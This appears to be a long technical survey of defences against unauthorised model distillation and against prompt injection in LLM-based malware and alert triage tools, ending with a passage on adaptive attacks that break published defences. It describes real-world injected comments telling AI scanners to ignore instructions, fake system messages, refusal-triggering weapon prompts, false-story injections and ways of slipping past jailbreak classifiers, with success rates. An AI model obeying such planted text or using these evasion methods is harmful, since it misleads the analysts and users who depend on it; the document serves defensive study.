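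Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the proxy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they report that the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary output scored 52%. Making the teacher choose its words more randomly lowered its accuracy by about 4% and left the student at 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount but reduced the student's to as little as 40%.

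In another comparison, the teacher kept 70% accuracy while its output left the student worse than before distillation. Adding randomness alone had that effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The method is clearly much better than random noise, but it still causes customers to get more wrong answers.

### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

Trace rewriting tries to avoid that problem. The teacher model reasons normally, and a second model then rewrites the trace, the written record of that reasoning, to make it poor training data while keeping the answer correct. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that simply instructing the second model to do this worked remarkably well.

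They then improved the instruction automatically, using a model to propose new instructions based on earlier ones and their scores. To score an instruction, the team trained small proxy students on text rewritten under it and measured how much less accurate these students were than ones trained on the original text. The team also tried using gradients to alter the numbers that represent each word inside a model. This optimises the damage more directly but risks producing text that harms only the proxies.

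Rewriting with the improved instruction reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose. Stronger students lost more accuracy, possibly because they learned the corrupted patterns more thoroughly. This matters because a serious copier would use a strong student. Since 61.3% was the largest reduction, a provider should plan for a smaller one.

Poisoned text is of little use if the copier can spot and discard it. Ma and colleagues say that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text when it is strong enough to work. They find the same fault, less often, in DOGe, a 2025 method that retrains the teacher's last layer. A copier who discards odd-looking responses would remove much of the poisoned text. Rewritten reasoning is harder to filter out because it reads well.

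A copier could train a small student model on a sample of the responses and find that they teach badly, even if the poison isn't recognisable by reading them. The copier could then keep the correct answers and discard the reasoning. Honest customers can't run this test as easily, and those who read the rewritten reasoning to find out why the model made a mistake won't see the steps the model took.

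The same technique can plant a watermark that links a trigger phrase to a particular response. Ma and colleagues detected it in student models with a few queries and almost no false alarms. The watermark is useful because companies that copy language models usually release the copies.

### What happens when the copier keeps training

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) say in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that all earlier tests of these defences they knew of measured the student model straight after distillation. A real laboratory, however, would probably go on to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

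The team first tested whether this extra step would benefit a copier. On three sets of maths problems, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than either alone. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more often on the first attempt.

Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students poisoned at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with an unpoisoned student, and they did better than one that had never copied the teacher. The highest strength did lasting damage, but only because the teacher had become useless. The researchers think providers would not accept even a 10%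 reduction.

The student in that test had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over fully to the much larger models that companies train. The result is plausible, though, because reinforcement learning weakens behaviour that leads to wrong answers, whatever its source. This reasoning would not extend to tasks whose results nobody can check automatically.

A related weakness of hiding the reasoning is that a specially trained model can expand a summary back into full reasoning. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this attack, known as trace inversion, in 2026. Javaheri and colleagues got useful reasoning by giving an ordinary weak model the summaries and final answers. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the hidden original, as long as it teaches the student model equally well. After reinforcement learning, students trained on reconstructed reasoning improved about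 as much as students trained on the full version.

The team first tested this on an open model, whose real reasoning they could use for comparison, and then on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing. Researchers have also recovered encrypted reasoning through providers' own interfaces.

The providers' tests suggest that the exact reasoning matters more. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security. Students trained on exact reasoning did better than students trained on high-level summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. But nobody had filled in the steps missing from the summaries, and the tasks were different. Hiding reasoning probably makes copying harder, but the benefit may be much smaller against a copier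 who can reconstruct the steps and pay for more training.

Withholding more of the answer would deprive customers of too much. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where a researcher needs the same steps as someone trying to copy the model. They suggest that defences should examine requests in batches, because a single request may not reveal what its sender intends.

### Finding the accounts behind a campaign

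The largest known campaigns would have been hard to detect one account at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, too few for an ordinary query limit to stop.

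Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Linked-account detection looks for features shared by accounts used in the same distillation campaign. Anthropic describes groups of accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Repetition in their requests also exposed them. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

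Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. The same difficulty arose in September, when OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated exchanges with the models and did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations. The company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence for this.

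A provider can block a group of accounts without knowing who owns them, so weak evidence about which company is behind a distillation campaign is less of a problem for defence than for sanctions or a lawsuit.

### Tying reasoning to one conversation and one account

Providers have also blocked some of the ways hidden reasoning leaks. The reasoning behind one answer can help a model with the next, so Anthropic's API returns it to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block" that Claude can read but the customer can't. The customer's software sends the block back with the next message, along with the rest of the conversation.

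Under this arrangement, a user could get Claude to print the reasoning it had decrypted by changing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a fix that binds each block of reasoning to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it. If any of those have changed, the interface rejects the request or, if the customer prefers, removes the affected blocks. For instance, changing the third message invalidates the reasoning behind every later answer.

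The technical documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes another check that restricts which models can read a block. Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from the earlier Claude Opus 5, but not the other way round. Without this check, a copier could take reasoning from a well-defended model to one with weaker safeguards.

On several recent models, only the account that created a block of hidden reasoning, or another account in the same organisation, can use it. Copiers therefore can't easily carry saved conversations over to new accounts after a ban. The restriction also protects customers, because a leaked conversation no longer exposes private information in its hidden reasoning.

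Classifiers cover requests that try to extract the model's reasoning by other means. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages and, 许 reports, has blocked several new kinds of attempt. Accounts that make repeated attempts face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started.

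OpenAI has taken similar steps. If someone edits an earlier message, its interface drops the reasoning that followed. O'Shei adds that OpenAI's classifiers check the instructions its models send to other software, since a model could copy its reasoning into those. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes these safeguards as part of a wider defence that also includes training the model to resist extraction and investigating coordinated campaigns.

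### What the providers' figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers the same result, describing the number of extracted reasoning tokens as "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

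Anthropic made this measurement itself, on real attackers. In one way this is more informative than a laboratory test, because the attackers had money at stake and time to adapt. But Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognises. A distiller who gave up on the hidden reasoning and collected summaries and answers instead would also appear in the figures as a success for the defence, even though Javaheri and colleagues found that such material can still train a good student model.

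Anthropic also says its classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). That rate does not measure the share of attacks that the classifiers miss.

OpenAI's main figure comes from a different kind of test, which O’Shei describes as an internal benchmark of attacks by OpenAI's own red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that these figures are averages over the company's tests.

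The drop is large enough to show that the known attacks now mostly fail. Outsiders who study the new defence may find other attacks, and this kind of benchmark can't estimate how often those would succeed. At the scale of the 2026 campaigns, if only 0.2% of 16 million attempts worked, the copier would still get 32,000 pieces of hidden reasoning. OpenAI therefore still needs to find and ban the accounts that keep trying.

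### Costs to customers and the argument over distillation

Preserved thinking breaks some legitimate software. Many developers shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, insert reminders partway through, or change the tools available to the model. All of these changes alter what came before a thinking block. A developer can set the interface to drop the affected reasoning, but the model then works without it and may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

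Anthropic accepts that some customers must change their software, and offers its own ways to summarise old messages and switch tools. It introduced the rule in stages, starting with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. Anthropic also says that when earlier messages stay the same, the interface can reuse previous work, which reduces cost and delay.

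Charging for blocked requests is harder to defend to honest customers, who may pay for a request and get no answer. Anthropic replies that free attempts help persistent attackers, and that it charges only where a safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. That limit keeps the total number of mistakes small, but a company that routinely asks a model to explain its reasoning could have far more requests wrongly blocked than the average customer. In testimony to a US Senate committee in April, Toner (2026) described the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

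O'Shei raises a more serious objection on behalf of people who supervise agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Written reasoning is not always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Hiding the reasoning may let the agent continue until it does something destructive. He adds that customers pay for the reasoning tokens.

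Providers give customers summaries that show some of the model's reasoning. A summary may leave out the detail that would have revealed a problem, and a supervisor can't know when that has happened. Customers can still record every command an agent runs and require approval for dangerous ones. Both measures are worth taking regardless, although they catch a problem later than the full reasoning might.

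People also disagree about whether unauthorised distillation is wrong, and how much it explains rival models' abilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes distillation as an efficient way to transfer skills between models, and Anthropic says that AI companies routinely distil their own. The objection is only to copying without permission, and the provider being copied decides what it permits. DeepSeek rebutted claims that it had built its R1 model this way, though accusers have since renewed them.

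The providers' strongest argument is that a student can learn a teacher's hacking skills without its safeguards, and if the copier publishes the student, nobody can add safeguards to every copy. This safety argument is much weaker for a student that has learned only to summarise documents. It also favours companies that lose business to cheaper copies. Anthropic replies that turning distillers away lost it a meaningful amount of revenue, amounting to trillions of tokens, and that doing nothing would have been easier. That loss is real, but Anthropic could lose more to a rival selling a cheap copy.

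Both companies have asked the US government to act against Chinese distillers, and officials have threatened sanctions. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that technology could also address the problem. Anthropic believes one company's defences are not enough, because copiers can move to a provider with weaker ones.

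## Hardening security tools that use language models

Security companies now build language models into their products to explain suspicious code, sort alerts and sometimes decide whether a file is malicious. This work exposes the models to prompt injection because they have to read text that attackers wrote.

### How a language model examines a file or an alert

Most programs are too long for a language model to read byte by byte. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which a parser first extracts the parts that seem informative, such as readable text, the names of the system functions the program calls, and details of its version and publisher. The model receives these parts with instructions to assess them, and returns a verdict, a confidence figure and an explanation.

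Some systems can also investigate files. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that calls decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code, and analyzes a program function by function. It logs each finding, and a separate tool checks the final report against the log. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems could not classify. About nine in ten of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 26% of the malware and flagged 4% of the harmless files. Those figures imply that more than half the files were malicious. In ordinary traffic, a 4% false-positive rate would mean 40,000 false alarms for every million harmless files, so a system like this belongs at the end of a pipeline, where it handles only the files that other tools cannot classify.

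Alert triage works similarly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a 2026 test in which a model starts from one alert and searches a company's security logs for evidence that the alert needs action. Outsiders write much of the text in those logs. Anyone who tries to log in chooses the username that the log records, and a web request can contain almost any text.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it analyzes as one sequence of tokens. A developer can mark where the material begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only imperfectly to treat the text between them differently.

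### What malware authors have tried

The first publicly documented attempt to evade malware detection by giving an AI model instructions was in an unfinished Windows program that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The program contained a message telling any AI model that read it to forget its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did not follow the message when given the code.

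More samples have turned up since. In October 2026, Fetterman (2026) reviewed 84 of them for the security group Cisco Talos in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. They came from four malware families and dated from January 2025 to July 2026. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. At least four other actors copied that comment word for word into nine of their scripts.

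The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. A typical technique presumably did worse, and the figure is not an estimate for any commercial product. Still, adding a comment takes so little effort that a one-in-three chance of success makes it well worthwhile for an attacker.

Other attackers have tried to stop the analysis instead of changing its result. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. ESET, the security company that runs the site, found a comment in the script asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. The comment does nothing when the script runs. It was apparently meant to make a language model refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the code that downloads more malware. WeLiveSecurity also mentions a software package that repeated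 one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its limit on input text before it got to the malicious part.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac backdoor that its researchers link to North Korea with high confidence. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and similar failures, placed between markers like those a triage tool might use. The messages seem designed to make a model treat its own session as failing and stop its analysis.

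None of these reports names a product that the text fooled. The attempt failed in Check Point's test, ESET and SentinelLABS describe attempts, and Talos reports test runs. No conventional scanner on VirusTotal detected the Mac backdoor when SentinelLABS wrote about it, but there is no evidence that the fake messages were the reason. A successful attack would be hard to notice because nobody investigates a file that the product has passed.

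### False stories work better than commands

Current models usually reject crude commands, but a plausible lie can still mislead them. Choi and colleagues took 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified. Adding explicit commands changed none of the verdicts to harmless, but adding a false description of the program as part of a legitimate security product changed 30 of them.

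GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the altered programs harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them as less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way. The attack may not have caused all of these lower ratings, because the team selected the programs by Gemini's original verdicts and counted downgrades from those, not from each model's own. Windows Defender had detected 39 of the programs before they were altered and missed 10 of those afterward, because the added material disturbed the patterns it looks for, not because of the story's content.

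In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) ran a similar test on security logs with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. They tried four kinds of injected text on three tasks, with 120 malicious log entries in each test. The middle columns below give the success rate of whichever attack worked best, and the last column gives the average across all attacks and tasks.

| Defence | Labelling an entry | Summarising it | Recommending a response | Average |
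|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Marking log text as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marking, and removing suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Marking, and allowing only fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The average success rate makes the defences look stronger than they are because it includes attacks that hardly ever worked. A real attacker would drop those, and would still succeed 20% to 38% of the time against the defence with the lowest average. As in the malware test, direct commands never changed a label, but text that pretended to come from the security team often did.

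Summaries failed most often. The model usually left the attack out or played it down instead of calling it harmless, so searching the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

### Building a safer pipeline

A tool should show the model which text came from the sample. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) encloses extracted text and code in markers, instructs the model not to follow anything inside them, and replaces most file names with neutral ones. The markers should be unpredictable, since the Mac backdoor imitated a tool's own markers. Comments don't affect what a script does, so the tool can also move them into a separate field before the model judges the code.

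Marking does little about lies. Choi and colleagues recommend separating claims, such as a line of text naming a well-known company, from facts, such as a digital signature that the parser has checked. The parser can then label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted for the model. The team didn't test this, but they did test a prompt telling Gemini to distrust a file's claims about itself. It cut harmless verdicts from 29 of 35 to 15, a large improvement for a few sentences of text, but 15 is still far too many to rely on the prompt. A verified signature doesn't prove that a file is harmless either, since LockerGoga had a valid one.

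The model's permissions should be as narrow as its job allows. Check Point warns about set-ups where a model decides the final verdict and can also run commands on the analyst's machine. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes how prompt injections have grown from single tricks into multistep attacks that resemble malware. A model that can only call a decompiler on an isolated machine, and cannot close alerts or edit the list of trusted files, can do little harm beyond giving a wrong answer.

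The model's answer should have a fixed structure, such as one of four labels plus the supporting evidence, and software should reject anything else. This keeps injected text from reaching an analyst as a persuasive paragraph, but the label can still be wrong. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time with marking alone and 33% when the model also had to pick from fixed answers.

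MARS can take the verdict away from the model altogether. The model lists what it thinks the program can do and rates each item's severity from 1 to 5, and fixed rules add up the score:

S = Σ w × m,

where w is the weight for that kind of behaviour and m rises with severity from 0.55 to 1.5. Suspicious function calls have a weight of 2.2, so at severity 4 (m = 1.25) they add 2.75. Signs that a program will restart itself with the computer have a weight of 2.0, and at severity 3 (m = 1) they add 2.0. The total is 4.75. If the thresholds were 2 for "suspicious" and 4 for "malicious", the program would count as malicious.

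Anyone can inspect such a score, and the vendor can recalculate old verdicts under new rules without running the model again. But across six models and 1,195 programs, the score was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than asking the model for a verdict. Unlike with a monotonic detector, an attacker can also lower the score by adding signs of harmlessness. These signs have a weight of −1.5, so one at severity 5 takes off 2.25 and leaves the program merely "suspicious", and two make it "benign". A builder who uses this method should count such signs only when the parser has verified them. Most products are probably better off with a direct verdict that cites its evidence.

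The tool then needs to combine the language model's verdict with results from detectors that do not read language, such as a decision-tree scanner or a sandbox that runs the file. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, said that some of these layers may also be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). The safest rule is to let the language model raise a file's risk rating but never lower it. A triage tool built to close false alarms can't follow that rule, but it can at least be limited to closing alerts when a separate lookup confirms the reason, for instance that the traffic came from the company's own scheduled scan.

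Instructions to an AI model embedded in a file are evidence that the file is malicious, because an ordinary program has little reason to tell a model not to analyse it. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable to work, so a defender can always search for it. A match should raise the file's suspicion score but not decide the verdict, because AI applications and security test files legitimately contain such text. The search will also miss text that misleads the model with a false story but gives no instructions.

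If the model refuses, returns an error or reads only part of a file, the tool should treat the analysis as unfinished and send the file to another detector or a person. Attackers could use this rule to fill the reviewers' queue with junk, so the next step should usually be automatic, such as running the file in a sandbox.

The table follows a script like the one ESET found through two pipelines.

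| Stage | Unsafe pipeline | Safe pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the script | Pastes the whole script below the instructions | Moves comments to a separate field and marks the rest as sample text |
| Searching for embedded instructions | Skips this step | Finds a weapons request unrelated to the code and raises the risk score |
| Asking the model | The model refuses and never assesses the download code | The model assesses the code, or refuses |
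| Handling a refusal | Finds no "malicious" label and passes the file | Records an unfinished analysis and sends the file to the sandbox |
| Result | The script runs and installs more malware | The sandbox records the download, and the product blocks the file |

Both pipelines could use the same model. The unsafe one fails because its software treats silence as a clean result.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

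Developers can also train the model itself. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, reserves special markers for the boundary between the instruction and the data, and strips those markers from any data that comes in. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on examples where the data sometimes contained a rival instruction. In simplified form, the training minimises

−log p(r | s, d + a),

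where s is the real instruction, d is the data, a is the injected text and r is the correct response to s alone. If a log entry contains an order to answer "benign", the model is still rewarded only for the label that the entry deserves.

This is adversarial training with text in place of pixels, and it has the same limitation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* that the developer must know which changes an attacker could make, and nobody can list every way of phrasing an injection. Adaptive attacks have got through such defences. The method also doesn't protect against a false story that contains no instruction. I would be wary of training a security tool's model to ignore injected text without reporting it, because an analyst needs to know about it.

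### Filter models

A filter model is a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks, or prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first version with one filter for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic says these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

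Attackers got past them by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps:

1. **One filter for the whole exchange.** It reads the answer together with the question, which makes coded language easier to recognise. It cost about 50% more to run than the two separate filters.
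2. **Two stages.** A small filter checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Since the small filter only escalates, its false alarms don't inconvenience users.
3. **A probe.** While the main model works, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe is a linear classifier that turns these numbers into a probability. It costs almost nothing because the main model has already done most of the work.

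The final system screens all traffic with the probe, then uses the probe and a larger filter together to evaluate whatever the probe flags. Anthropic paid people to attack each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand |
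|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One filter for the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system adds roughly 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. Both figures are low enough to make filters practical for products that handle many files.

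The robustness figures are less certain. With a single success in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system. In 1,700 hours of testing the final system, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The paid testers hadn't managed that against the two-stage version either, but experts outside that programme used automated tools and much effort to find universal jailbreaks for it, which are attacks that work across many questions.

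A security vendor can use this design. A filter that checks both the sample and the model's answer could detect, for example, an answer that omits the code that downloads a file. But Anthropic trained its filters to recognise weapons questions, and its figures don't show how well a filter would detect instructions hidden in malware, so a vendor would have to train and test its own. A vendor that rents its model through an API usually can't add a probe, because it has no access to the activations. In a product that reads a million files a day, even a refusal rate of 0.05% would send 500 harmless files a day to the next stage.

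Filters of this kind can also create the weakness that GuardBreaker targeted. They are meant to block requests for help with a nuclear weapon, so a scanner built on a general-purpose model has to expect blocked files and escalate them.

### What longer reasoning adds

Models that reason before answering can often detect instructions that don't belong to their task. Zaremba and colleagues tested this in January 2025 by having OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini answer questions using web pages that contained injected instructions. The models had no special training against these attacks, but in most settings the attacks' success rate fell to zero as the models reasoned for longer. In a separate test, human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview break its content rules at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest.

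Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could look for a request that the rules arguably allowed. The team also notes that a model must already be able to tell data from instructions, which more reasoning doesn't guarantee. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself, and their attacks succeeded more often when a prompt got the model to reason less, especially against the smaller o1-mini.

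Judging malware is closer to the ambiguous case. All three models in Choi and colleagues' test had reasoning switched on, and Gemini still accepted the false story for 30 of 35 programs. Without verified evidence, longer reasoning can't establish whether a program came from the company it names. A vendor with a limited computing budget should prioritize signature checks and a sandbox, and save longer reasoning for the files they leave unresolved.

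## Testing whether a defence works

Many published defences did well in their makers' tests but failed soon afterwards, usually because those tests used attacks that took no account of how the defence worked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle that has lasted more than a decade, in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with an adaptive attack. The main exceptions are adversarial training and certificates.

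### Gradient masking and the early adaptive tests

Many attacks on neural networks, such as PGD, follow the gradient. A defence that makes the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking, can beat these attacks without making the model any more robust. The harmful changes to the input still exist, and an attacker who searches in another way can find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The makers of all nine claimed robustness against white-box attacks, but seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Some contained a step with no usable gradient. Others added fresh randomness to each answer, or used such a long computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues worked around each obstacle, for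 instance by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

Developers of defences responded by writing adaptive attacks on their own work. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke all thirteen recent defences they tested in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many of the developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

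One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps between many small plateaus, and the gradient reflects only the plateau the input is on. With adversarial training added, its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the input, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better than that, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the model weaker.

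Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise and checking whether the model's scores changed unusually. Its makers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks are easy to spot this way because some leave the image very close to a boundary between classes and others make the model unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector never caught the final version of their attack. A vendor who tests an attack detector only on attacks from a public library could easily miss the same weakness.

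### The same mistake with language models

Makers of defences for language models have mostly gone back to fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what those results were worth. They took 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked them in four ways:

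- gradient methods adapted to text;
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns to write attacks from feedback on its earlier ones;
- a search that repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks;
- an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

For each defence the team chose the kind of attack that seemed likeliest to work.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adapted automated attacks |
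|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changing the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on example attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on example attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |
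| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The same defence could therefore look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on which attacks the tester used.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions as before. Even without information about the second run, the attacker's search found text that worked only in the first. The success rate was 76%, and it rose to 95% once the attacker knew about the second run.

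People still did better than the automated methods. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case. That comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them were trying and only one had to succeed, but real attackers have the same advantage. The automated attacks also had a lot of computing power, and the search against filter models used the filter's confidence score, so a product that hides its score would be somewhat harder to attack. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed.

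In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two small models and got similar results. Every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. A trained detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one model and 10% on the other.

In *Self-Evolving Defense* (September 2026), Le, Gondi and colleagues tested two static guards, which don't change in response to attacks, on an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Llama Guard 3, direct harmful requests succeeded 2.8% of the time and a fixed set of jailbreaks 8.2%. X-Teaming, an attack that revises its requests based on the agent's replies, succeeded 39.9% of the time against Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% against the other guard, SafeHarbor. From these results, the team concludes that adaptive attackers compromise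 a static guard in roughly one episode in three.

The fraction does not hold generally. X-Teaming succeeded only 50% of the time with no guard, and a second adaptive attack succeeded more than 93% of the time against both guards. With two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, X-Teaming got past the same guards in only 10% to 16% of episodes. The choice of model and attack mattered more than the choice of guard. Le and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, which adds a new rule after each failure and limited X-Teaming's success rate to 7.8%. That defence needs to be tested by someone who tries to exploit the way it learns.

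### The maker's first two steps

A maker should start with a threat model precise enough for an experiment to refute. For example, a scanner's maker could claim that an attacker who has a copy of the scanner, and may add any content to a malicious program without changing what it does, gets fewer than 5% of the malicious programs it normally detects past it. "Resists adversarial attacks" is too vague. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) follows Kerckhoffs' principle and requires that anything the maker keeps secret be easy to replace and not discoverable by querying the product.

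The second step is a standard set of attacks. For image classifiers this is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to run without any tuning. Badly chosen settings had been a common reason for flattering results. It has four parts:

1. **Auto-PGD with the usual loss.** Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
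2. **Auto-PGD with a different loss.** This version aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, instead of the most harmful change within the budget.
4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The second loss deals with one kind of gradient masking. In its simplest form, for an input that the model classifies correctly, it is

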